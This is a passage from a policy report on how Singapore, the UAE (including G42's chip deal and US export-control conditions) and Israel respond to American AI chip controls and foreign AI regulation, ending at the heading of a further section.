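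Under local law, a distributor in Singapore who wants to send an AI server to a third country needs a permit if the server is on Singapore's own list. A "catch-all" clause also requires a permit for an unlisted server if the buyer is likely to use it for weapons of mass destruction. If only the United States controls the server and the buyer wants it for an ordinary chatbot, the act does not forbid the export.

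The third distributor can still commit an offence in Singapore by lying about the shipment. The *Joint Advisory* (2025) that Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued on 4 April warned that the government would act against anyone using "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that apply to them. Singapore would thus punish a false declaration about who will receive the server, but not the export itself. Only the United States could punish an exporter who broke the American rule openly.

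The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that about 200 countries could each issue their own export controls, and that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them all. It does enforce controls that many countries have agreed on, because a small state depends on common rules. He also gave a diplomatic reason, the need "to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025).

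For companies, the difference between enforcing a foreign rule and respecting it can be small. The Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann reads the advisory as meaning that buyers in Singapore will in practice have to comply with the export controls of the country their goods come from. The government helps to pay for this through a grant, launched in October 2025, that covers work on trade compliance. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026) describes the grant in response to a question about both American technology restrictions and Chinese controls on rare earths.

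### Chips that never reach Singapore

Much of the American concern is about chips that Singapore's customs officers never see. Nvidia attributed about 22 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while the trade ministry found that deliveries to the country were worth less than 1 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. On those figures, more than 95 percent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore went elsewhere:

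1 − (1 ÷ 22) ≈ 95%

Regional headquarters often pay for goods that a factory ships straight to another country, so the gap doesn't by itself show that anyone diverted chips, but it does make diversion harder to detect. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 21 November that "we have no control, no visibility" over how buyers use those chips in other countries (Yew, 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*).

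The destination part of the American rule seems poorly suited to this problem. It requires a licence for chips that go to Singapore, which Wong said the government can monitor. It does not apply when a company in Singapore pays for chips that the supplier ships from Taiwan to a country not on the list, although the checks on the buyer's ownership and use still apply.

Wong may also have understated what Singapore's law could do. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers brokering, which includes arranging a sale that moves controlled goods from one foreign country to another, even if they never enter Singapore. Brokers of certain listed goods must register. Parliament has therefore already accepted the principle of regulating such deals, and the government could extend this regulation to AI chips by changing the lists. Singapore would still need the receiving country's help to find out what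 happens to the chips after delivery.

### Is Singapore's position changing?

Singapore's legal position has hardly changed. In February 2025 the trade ministry said that Singapore did not "currently" have a legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and that its customs officers helped foreign investigators as far as the law allowed. In November 2026 Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce America's controls.

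Singapore's practical help with US enforcement has grown. Tham reports that in June 2025 BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, with the government's help. After the new rule, Prime Minister Wong offered to facilitate further checks. On 24 November he went further, saying that the two governments were trying "to work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Wong Pei Ting (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, adds that the prime minister called this complex because Singapore does not know where all the chips end up.

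Unlike help with a single case, a standing mechanism for American inspectors to check data centres in Singapore routinely would make American export controls operate on Singaporean territory without any change in Singaporean law. The government could still accurately say that it was not enforcing those controls, but it would make little difference to a data centre manager which country's officials carried out an inspection.

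Some reports make the shift sound larger than the evidence supports. AsiaOne's December article paraphrases the prime minister as saying that Singapore would ensure businesses complied with export controls imposed by other countries. That would be a major change, but the paraphrase conflicts with his direct statements that Singapore cannot enforce such controls on America's behalf. The narrower reading, that Singapore will share information and punish dishonesty, fits everything else ministers said that month.

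Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information to help its own investigation but had not received all of it. The arrangement would be hard to present as a partnership if Singapore opened its data centres to inspection but got only some of the information it asked for.

It would also test Balakrishnan's promise to treat all trading partners alike. China has export controls on rare earths and could ask for a similar mechanism to trace where the rare earths go. Singapore could agree, which would let two rival powers inspect companies on its territory, or it could refuse and explain why the American request was different.

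Adding the chips that Washington restricts to Singapore's own control list would be a clearer change, because its customs officers could then refuse permits. Singapore went beyond multilateral rules in 2022, when it imposed its own sanctions on Russia, including export controls, as AEB's *The relevance of export control compliance in Singapore* notes. But those sanctions followed an invasion, which a small state has obvious reasons to oppose. Controls on AI chips would mean siding with one of Singapore's largest trading partners against another.

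## What did the UAE accept in return for American chips?

The United Arab Emirates has been through several rounds of negotiations with American officials over access to chips, while Singapore is still working out with them what "trusted access" would require. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, gave up Chinese hardware and agreed to let American officials check who uses its data centres. It now has until April 2027 to become an American company or apply again for its right to buy chips without a licence.

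### From Huawei to Microsoft

G42 is formally a private company, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its choice of suppliers is therefore close to state policy.

In December 2023, about three weeks after the United States began to require licences for advanced chips shipped to the UAE, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei. Huawei, a Chinese company, had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. Fortune (2023) reported that G42 was winding down its ties with Huawei and other Chinese partners to satisfy the US government and protect its relationships with American companies.

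Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal, and called it the first of its kind. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, so an American company became responsible for some of the checking that export officials would otherwise do.

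*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the Biden administration supported the partnership while tightening its chip controls. Microsoft's investment did not remove the licence requirement.

G42's realignment was narrower than a break with China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* found that Emirati officials claimed to be decoupling from China in AI but wanted to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States. TNW reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Outsiders have no way to test his claim.

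### The 2025 framework and the first licences

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a framework that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It covers the security of models, chips and data, and Emirati investment in AI infrastructure in both countries.

The best-known figure for the framework came from anonymous sources during the talks. Fortune (2025) reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. A fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at about 50,000 for 2025 to 2027. G42's share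 alone would have been 20 to 30 times that cap, though perhaps over a longer period.

The chips arrived much more slowly. In October 2025, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investment, the United States approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. That excluded G42, which responded by promoting its "gold-standard" safeguards against chips being diverted to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

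On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It allowed Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the same quantity on the same terms.

The approved 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year in the reported framework. They would fill at most 2 percent of the campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Middle East Institute researcher Mohammed Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts the figure at 100 megawatts. Before July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached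 G42, according to Just Security.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from two restrictive country groups to A:5, the most favoured group. Under BIS's enforcement policy at the time, that move alone would have freed ordinary buyers in the UAE from the licence requirement for chips. Covington explains that BIS prevented this by keeping a licence requirement specifically for the UAE and exempting recipients it names in a list.

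The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for military goods, satellites and other sensitive items. The Federal Register text sets out the rules for buyers in the UAE.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
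| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list |

American companies have broader rights to import into Abu Dhabi than G42 does. Microsoft can import chips indefinitely, along with items such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre, while G42 can import only chips, and only for 270 days after the rule took effect.

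The list also favours large cloud providers over everyone else. If a private hospital group in Dubai wants its own server with advanced Nvidia chips, its supplier needs a licence. G42 cannot buy the server and hand it over, because every end user has to be on the list. The hospital group could apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Most companies will find it easier to rent computing power from G42 or an American provider.

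The rule widens licence exceptions for recipients that BIS approves by name and leaves the underlying controls in place, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Many news reports wrongly described it as making sensitive American technology licence-free for the UAE. BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but this number is a poor measure of the change's value because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

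Emirati investors also get a smaller benefit. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the new status reduces some mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

### How could G42 become a "U.S. company"?

According to the introduction to the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for continued approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define the phrase. Elsewhere, American chip controls depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is separate from where the company is registered or who holds most of its shares.

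The binding part of the rule is stricter than the introduction. Under a note to the list, the approval of both companies "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention becoming American. Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that the approval lapses unless the companies become American first. Read literally, though, the note means that even a company that had become American would need BIS to publish a notice to keep its approval.

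G42 has been considering at least two ways to meet the condition. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 might sell some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, TNW, citing Bloomberg, was reporting exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

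Selling a majority of G42 to Americans would not necessarily give them control. If three American funds each bought 17 percent, for example, Americans would own 51 percent of the company, but a single Emirati shareholder with the other 49 percent could still dominate it. A new American holding company could have an office in Virginia and still take instructions from Abu Dhabi. BIS will have to decide whether arrangements like these are enough, and it has not published a test.

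TNW's claim that American ownership would turn a temporary licence into something like a property right seems too strong. Even Amazon and Microsoft had to be put on a BIS list to receive chips in the UAE without a licence, and BIS can change that list. American ownership would improve G42's position but not make it permanent.

### What did the November 2026 chip rule change?

The November rule left the UAE off its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion, but it added a licence requirement that can apply to G42. The July approvals do not override controls based on who uses the chips and for what, and Morrison Foerster's analysis shows that BIS included the new control on remote access among these. G42 therefore still needs a licence to buy chips for a data centre that rents more than the threshold amount of computing power (about 760 H100 chips) to Chinese-owned companies.

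The November rule also created some legal uncertainty. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had based the UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips on a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule abolished that requirement and restored the older one for certain country groups, which no longer included the UAE. BIS's summary of the rule does not address the UAE, but BIS presumably kept a separate requirement for it. Otherwise, ordinary Emirati buyers would need a licence for weaker chips but not for stronger ones, and G42's deadline would be pointless.

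The April deadline and the undefined condition are missing from that summary too. The November rule gave G42 another reason to come under an American ultimate parent, because it would then not need the new destination licence in Singapore, Malaysia or the other listed countries. G42's July approval covers only the UAE, so without such a parent, a G42 data centre in Malaysia would need a licence.

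The UAE also has more to lose than most countries from BIS's threat to downgrade those that tolerate evasion of export controls, because it has just gained its place in Country Group A:5.

### The conditions

G42 accepted some of the terms, and the Emirati government accepted others. The public knows that most of them exist but has few details.

| What the UAE or G42 accepted | What is known | What remains unclear |
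|---|---|---|
| Removing Chinese hardware | G42 announced it in 2023; Helberg says US officials checked | How they checked |
| Security and reporting duties | Conditions of the November 2025 approval | The requirements themselves |
| Monitoring of G42's data centres | Meant to show that no one gains access in breach of US export rules | What American officials can see |
| Controls against diversion | UAE authorities work with a US export control officer in the country | How many shipments they inspect and what they find |
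| Investment in the United States | A pledge of $1.4 trillion, and matching investment in AI infrastructure | How much investment each chip approval requires |
| G42 becoming American | The deadline of 6 April 2027 | What counts as American |

In January 2026, Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to build. Publication would also help other small states such as Singapore, which is trying to negotiate similar access and cannot look up what G42 had to do.

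In an April 2026 statement, the State Department praised G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", the company's system for managing sensitive technology, and referred to "jointly agreed security and governance requirements" without disclosing them (The National, 2026). The phrase "jointly agreed" suggests that the Emirati side helped to write the requirements.

The monitoring system goes further than ordinary export controls, which usually depend on paperwork and occasional inspections. Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was breaking the rules when using its clusters in the UAE. He called it "unprecedented". The United States would have continuing oversight of some of the UAE's most important infrastructure, though it may see only records of customers and chips rather than the data the chips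 process.

The $1.4 trillion investment pledge is about 2.6 times the UAE's GDP in 2024. Emirati investors own what they buy, so the money is not only a payment for chips. In July 2026 the UAE's trade minister said the country was ahead of schedule. Such pledges often include investments that would have happened anyway, so the real cost is hard to estimate.

### AI rules at home

None of the published conditions concerns how Emirati companies design, test or sell AI systems. The UAE has no AI act, and the American deals have given it no reason to write one. In June 2026 it signed the Pax Silica statement in support of "pro-innovation" frameworks, which weighs against writing one. The UAE's binding rules that most resemble European ones are the data protection laws of its financial free zones.

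A hospital in Abu Dhabi could deploy a diagnostic system without the assessment that the EU's AI Act will require, but American law determines whether the hospital can own the chips the system runs on.

This is hard to reconcile with the UAE's own aim of "sovereign AI". The National (2026) describes this aim as keeping sensitive work in health care, finance, defence and government under domestic law rather than under the control of foreign cloud providers. Eric Leandri, who runs the Emirati AI company Aleria, said the country needs sovereign AI for only about 30 percent of what it does, but that this part is the most critical. Although Emirati law can govern the data in that 30 percent, it cannot guarantee a supply of new chips. If G42 becomes American, the data centre's operator may also fall under American law.

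### Were the conditions too weak?

Several American critics think the United States asked for too little. Just Security, a US legal and policy journal, argues that in July the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. On this view, the Commerce Department gave up its main means of control. While G42 needed a licence for every purchase, the department could attach conditions to each licence, including limits on remote access by Chinese customers. It cannot do this for chips that no longer need a licence.

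The article makes a good case about the loss of leverage, but "near-unfettered access" overstates G42's freedom, since the approval expires after nine months and covers only the UAE. The November rule has since restored much of the control over Chinese customers, at least above the threshold. The rule does not replace whatever the 2025 licences required on physical security or protecting models from theft. G42 has promised to build a monitoring system that might cover some of this, but that promise is weaker than a legal condition for receiving the next shipment.

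Other critics object to the Trump family's business ties with Emirati investors. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, shortly before the president returned to office. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. After BIS promised to review MGX's applications favourably, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In a report, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee counted at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty investment and raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

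Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing. He said it assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. The approvals of November 2025 partly support him, because Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips as G42. His argument explains the July rule less well, because that rule favoured the UAE over both Saudi Arabia and Israel. Another possible explanation is the UAE's support for the United States in the war with Iran, which BIS cites in the rule. The order of events does not show which motive mattered, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

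The critics may also overestimate what the UAE gained, because chips are useful only in working data centres. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. The article estimates that a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance would make the returns on building in the UAE lower than in the United States.

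### Coercion, bargain or dependence?

The argument that the United States coerced G42 rests on how few alternatives the company had. American companies design the chips G42 wants, and the US government could delay them indefinitely. G42 was under enough pressure that it considered selling a majority of itself to keep a supplier. The US government left G42 out of the October 2025 approvals, and Just Security reports that the Commerce Department released chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. CSIS found that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for the controls but resented how the United States applied them and how it classified their country.

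But the UAE also pursued these deals and got much of what it wanted. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by TNW, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. Within a few months, the country moved from a restricted group to the most favoured one. TNW says G42 also "volunteered to be watched", though it may have done so because it had few alternatives. Soliman describes the Gulf states as trusted hubs in an American-led system and sees benefits for American cloud companies that want to serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf.

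Only the United States can change the terms on its own, which makes it hard to call this a bargain between willing partners. Just Security warns that the arrangement may not survive a change of leadership in Washington or a shift in regional politics. The UAE cannot easily take back its investments or rebuild the relationship with Huawei that G42 gave up. Under the reported framework, American companies would own four fifths of the chips, even though the chips would be in the UAE.

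"Dependence bought with capital" describes the result better than either alternative, though the dependence is partly mutual. Just Security expects the deal to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy, and American companies will have expensive equipment in Abu Dhabi that they want to keep running. The UAE is also hedging through MGX, which has invested in a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI developer Mistral. Few small states could copy this approach because few have a trillion dollars to invest.

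The April deadline will show how much bargaining power that money has given the UAE. If BIS extends G42's approval while Emirati shareholders keep control, capital and military support will have been enough to preserve the country's access to chips. If G42 has to hand control to American owners, the UAE will have kept that access by giving up the company that was supposed to make it an independent AI power.

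## Whose AI rules do Israeli companies and regulators follow?

Israel's AI companies encounter foreign rules mainly when they sell abroad. High-tech makes up about 17 percent of the country's GDP and more than half of its exports, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds technology companies. Israel has not had to remake a leading company to get American chips, whereas the UAE may have to remake G42. At home, Israeli AI companies must obey general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, but the government's AI principles are not binding.

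### The 2023 policy

*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), prepared by the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology with the Ministry of Justice, is the main statement of the country's approach. It favors sector rules over a general AI act but recommends that the government reconsider this choice periodically. Each regulator decides whether its industry needs AI rules and, where possible, starts with "soft" tools such as voluntary standards and self-regulation. A banking regulator, for example, could issue guidance, try out a rule with a few banks, and make it binding only if the guidance failed.

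Consistency with rules abroad is one of the policy's six regulatory principles. Israeli rules should match the approaches of "leading countries and international organizations" as far as possible, so that companies face fewer barriers across borders. The ministry did not choose between those countries, so the policy does not help regulators when American and European rules differ.

The ministry adapted its ethical principles from the OECD's, with some changes, including a reference to Israeli leadership in innovation. It also said that nobody should use the principles to interpret existing law, so a rejected job applicant, for example, would gain nothing by citing them in court.

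IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says Israel avoided an AI act because a rigid law could fall out of step with changing foreign rules, and exporters would then have to comply with both. The EU's later postponement of its high-risk duties supports this reasoning. Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* attributes the choice to Israeli governments' difficulty in passing new kinds of legislation quickly. They had been amending the privacy law piece by piece since 2011. Both explanations may be true, since a government that expects a bill to take years has good reason to prefer guidance.

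The policy relied on a new coordination centre to advise regulators. IAPP thought most of these regulators might lack the skills to write AI guidance. The centre was to have no enforcement powers, and at first it had no money. The Israel Innovation Authority reports that by April 2026 the government had set up the centre, along with a forum of regulators and a panel of outside experts.

Israel still has no general AI statute. According to the legal directory Legal 500's 2026 guide, it has enacted no binding AI regulations, though members of parliament have proposed bills on subjects such as deepfakes. AI in Arabia's *Israel's AI Act* (2026) reports that an Israeli "AI Basic Act" took effect on 14 January 2026, but the article appears to confuse Israel with Taiwan. The website's summary of the article names Taiwan, and the article itself gives Israel's budget in New Taiwan dollars and calls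 the country an "island nation".

### Finance, health and privacy

In finance, a team from several ministries published its final report on AI in December 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the report recommends paying particular attention to high-risk uses and keeping financial institutions responsible for the AI systems they use, including those bought from other companies. A bank that rents a credit-scoring model from a start-up, for example, would still be responsible for an unfair loan refusal. How far these recommendations bind a bank depends on what its regulator does with them.

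Israel's definition of AI for the financial sector draws on both the OECD's and the EU's, according to Legal 500. This is poor evidence of a Brussels effect, because the EU's definition closely follows the OECD's.

In health, the government has concentrated on giving companies and researchers access to data. It has chosen providers to build national health data collections, and virtual research rooms for working with this data already operate. The Innovation Authority also proposes a regulatory sandbox for healthcare, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product while the regulator works out what rules the product needs. Israel's existing rules on medical products continue to apply in the meantime.

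Privacy is where Israeli AI guidance comes closest to European law. In April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published a draft guideline on how the privacy law applies to AI:

- Companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what data it processes and how (Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *Israeli Privacy Regulator Issues Draft Guidelines on Privacy in AI*).
- Someone who posts personal details on social media has not generally consented to their use for training AI, as Gornitzky (2025) explains.
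- Online platforms must try to prevent scraping, the automated copying of their users' data, and may have to report it as a serious security incident.
- People can demand access to their data in AI systems and have errors corrected.

The authority planned to base its enforcement on the guideline once Amendment 13, the privacy reform that moved Israeli law closer to the EU's, took effect in August 2025 (EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025)). But the Legal 500 guide still described it as a draft in 2026, with changes expected before it became binding. The authority has meanwhile issued a practical guide to techniques that protect personal data during AI development and use, which *Israeli Privacy Regulator Issues Guidelines on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in AI Systems* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) dates to late December 2025.

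Israeli judges have gone further than most regulators. In March 2026, in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, the Supreme Court required people to check AI output before relying on it. According to Legal 500, the court also barred public bodies from handing their discretion to automated systems when individual rights are at stake. It has separately ruled that businesses must be open with consumers who use a chatbot. The AI Act contains similar requirements on human oversight and chatbots, but a court could reach the same results through ordinary administrative and consumer law.

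### Why exporters look abroad first

Suppose a company in Tel Aviv sells hiring software. An Israeli employer that uses it must obey a 1988 law against discrimination in employment, as well as the privacy law. An employer in Munich will have duties under the AI Act from December 2027, and so will the Tel Aviv company as the provider. An employer in New York City must have the software independently audited for bias. If most of the company's revenue comes from Munich and New York, it will design for those customers first, and it will probably sell Israeli employers a version made for one of those markets.

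Foreign customers can also enforce their requirements faster than a regulator. The Munich employer can require documentation and testing in the contract now, and buy from someone else if the company refuses. IAPP expected Israeli companies to adopt responsible AI practices mainly because of such contracts, and expected the government's policy to have only a marginal effect.

Some foreign rules reach Israeli workplaces even when a company has no foreign customers. The Legal 500 guide advises companies that use AI at work to voluntarily follow standards like those of California or New York City, to reduce the risk of being sued. This is de facto spread from American states and cities rather than from the EU.

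Foreign companies and investors probably add to the pressure to follow foreign AI rules. Multinational companies run more than 400 research centres in Israel, and Nvidia alone employs about 5,000 people there. The parent companies presumably set most of their compliance policies at headquarters. International investors made up 60 percent of investors in Israeli high-tech in 2025, and they may also ask whether a start-up can legally sell its product in their home markets.

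The evidence for all this is thin. IAPP made a prediction, and the lawyers' advice does not show how many clients take it. The export and investment figures show that companies have an incentive to follow foreign rules, but not how many have started preparing for the AI Act or what they have changed in their products.

### What the 2026 draft strategy proposes

In April 2026, the Innovation Authority published a draft of its strategy for industry comment. The Authority wants Israel to be a flexible place to develop AI, while "final products must meet the regulatory requirements of all major target markets". It says Israeli regulation should follow the standards of those markets, "above all the United States", but also the EU, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states. It argues that rules much stricter than America's would drive companies to develop and test elsewhere, and that unclear rules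 would do as much damage.

The Authority argues that regulation slows adoption, citing a figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that only 20 percent of EU companies use AI. The figure is weak evidence for this because Eurostat published it in December 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied to anyone, and the Authority gives no comparable figure for a country with lighter rules.

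The draft contains several proposals to make Israeli products easier to export. Israel would develop safety certification for robots, drones and autonomous vehicles together with foreign regulators. It would send experts to at least three to five working groups in international standards bodies. It would also ask its partners in Pax Silica to accept the results of its regulatory sandboxes.

The Authority's model is Israel's National Drone Initiative, in which companies flew drones while officials drafted licensing rules. The Authority contrasts this with the EU's sandboxes, where companies test whether they comply with existing rules. An Israeli maker of delivery robots could, for example, test its robots in a port while the regulator designed a safety test. If Japan accepted the results, the company could avoid a second trial there.

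That last step is the hardest. The Authority concedes that Pax Silica's members have not yet worked out how to recognise each other's regulation. The EU also withheld recognition from Switzerland on medical devices, even after the Swiss had passed equivalent rules.

On chip controls, the Authority wants Israel to move from the middle tier to "Tier 1" in whatever replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 chip rule created no new tiers, so the nearest equivalent to Tier 1 is now perhaps Country Group A:5, which does not include Israel. Ordinary Israeli buyers presumably need no licence for advanced chips now, so joining A:5 would mainly help with other sensitive goods and protect Israel somewhat against future restrictions.

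None of these targets is government policy merely because an agency has published them. The main Israeli texts differ a good deal in status.

| Text | Status | Main point for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy, December 2023 | Ministry policy, not binding | Sector rules; consistency with leading countries |
| National AI programme, 2025 | Government programme | Compatibility with international rules and standards |
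| Privacy guideline, April 2025 | Still a draft in 2026 | Consent, disclosure and access to data |
| Report on AI in finance, December 2025 | Final recommendations | Financial firms answer for the AI they use |
| Innovation Authority strategy, April 2026 | Draft for comment | Follow target markets, the United States first |
| Government decision, June 2026 | Adopted | Computing power, training and alliances |

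The 2025 programme aims for compatibility without specifying a country (Israel Innovation Authority 2025). The government's decision of 16 June 2026 is mostly about capacity. It sets a target of 100,000 processors and promises a national AI institute and more international partnerships (Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026)). JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse* also reports stronger defences against deepfakes, but its summary mentions neither an AI act nor a preference for American standards.

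Even adopted targets can be a poor guide to what will happen. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reported in August that the directorate in charge had published no itemised budget. The 100,000 processors would cost about $13.5 billion. Officials were reportedly willing to buy only 3,000 to 6,000 for government and universities and leave the rest to private companies. The institute has moved ahead, with an announcement in November (NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле создан Национальный институт искусственного интеллекта* (2026)).

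Globes also reported that the government planned to build its supercomputer abroad because construction would be faster there. The supercomputer would then be subject to the host country's law, and Israel would depend on American permission to ship the chips there. At the same time, the directorate wants an Israeli language model in case foreign companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI cut off access for political reasons.

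### Defence and dual-use products

Many Israeli AI companies sell to both military and civilian customers, and the law that applies can change from one sale to the next. The AI Act's defence exemption does not cover a product sold for both military and civilian use. If an army lends an exempt system to the police, the police must make sure it complies with the Act, because law enforcement does not count as defence.

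Israel's export controls also depend on how the technology will be used. Under a 2007 law, the Ministry of Defence licenses exports of military equipment and of listed dual-use technology meant for defence. The Ministry of Economy licenses exports of listed dual-use technology meant for civilian purposes. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among other states, but it has copied the agreement's dual-use list into its own law.

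A hypothetical company in Haifa sells software that recognises faces in drone video. Its obligations depend on the buyer, even if the code stays the same.

| Buyer | EU AI Act | Israeli export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli army | Does not apply | None, because nothing leaves Israel |
| German army, for defence only | Exempt | Ministry of Defence, if the technology is listed |
| German police | Applies; live use in public places is banned, with narrow exceptions | Depends on whether Israel classes the use as defence |
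| German football stadium, to spot banned fans | Applies; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Ministry of Economy, if the technology is listed |

If the company also sells the drone, and the drone contains controlled American parts, American law may require a licence to send it to Germany or anywhere else.

The Innovation Authority hopes to make such cases more common. It complains that AI from the defence sector seldom reaches civilian markets in an organised way and proposes a research institute to help transfer it. Battlefield experience might show that a military system works under pressure, but it would not by itself satisfy the AI Act. A company that takes such a system to the stadium would also have to produce documents the army may never have asked for, such as records of how it checked its training data for bias.

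Private companies also restrict military use of AI. The Authority lists as a remaining risk for Israel that technology providers may limit defence uses in their terms of service, and says Microsoft has already done so. An American company's contract can therefore restrict how Israel's armed forces use AI even where Israeli and EU law do not. The Authority's answer is to keep a limited computing capacity under state control for defence and classified work, and to rely on private companies and allies for much of the rest.

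### Is Israel following Washington?

Israel has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but apparently not ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* has entries up to June 2026 but lists no Israeli ratification. The EU ratified in May 2026. Israel's signature is weak evidence of alignment with Europe, because the United States signed on the same day.

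Five months later, more than 60 countries signed a declaration on ethical and responsible AI at a summit in Paris, but Israel, the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In *Israel's AI dilemma*, Zamir-Yaffe, who heads AI work at the RISE Israel Institute, considers whether Israel acted out of its own interest in light regulation or simply deferred to Washington. She suspects deference, since she sees no AI strategy that could have guided the decision.

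Her suspicion is reasonable for the declaration, but it does not explain why Israel has no AI act. Israeli officials had concluded by October 2022 that AI needed no special legislation, more than two years before the Trump administration began opposing AI regulation abroad. American influence is clearer in security policy. Israel was a founding member of Pax Silica and wants better standing in American chip controls. Israel's wording about foreign rules has also shifted, from "leading countries" in 2023 to "above all the United States" in 2026, but a different body wrote the later text, and the government has not adopted it.

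Israel follows a mixture of foreign rules rather than aligning with either power. Exporters adopt the rules that apply to their customers, and security policy stays close to that of the US. The Innovation Authority has made this a deliberate plan of flexible rules at home and compliance abroad. The government as a whole looks less deliberate. Globes counts four national AI plans in seven years and says the directorate and the Authority are pursuing separate quantum computing projects without coordination. Israel has changed binding law to suit the EU mainly in privacy, where the EU offers free data flows in return. For most AI products, it has left companies to work out which foreign rules they need to follow.

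## Can a small state gain by keeping looser rules than larger powers?

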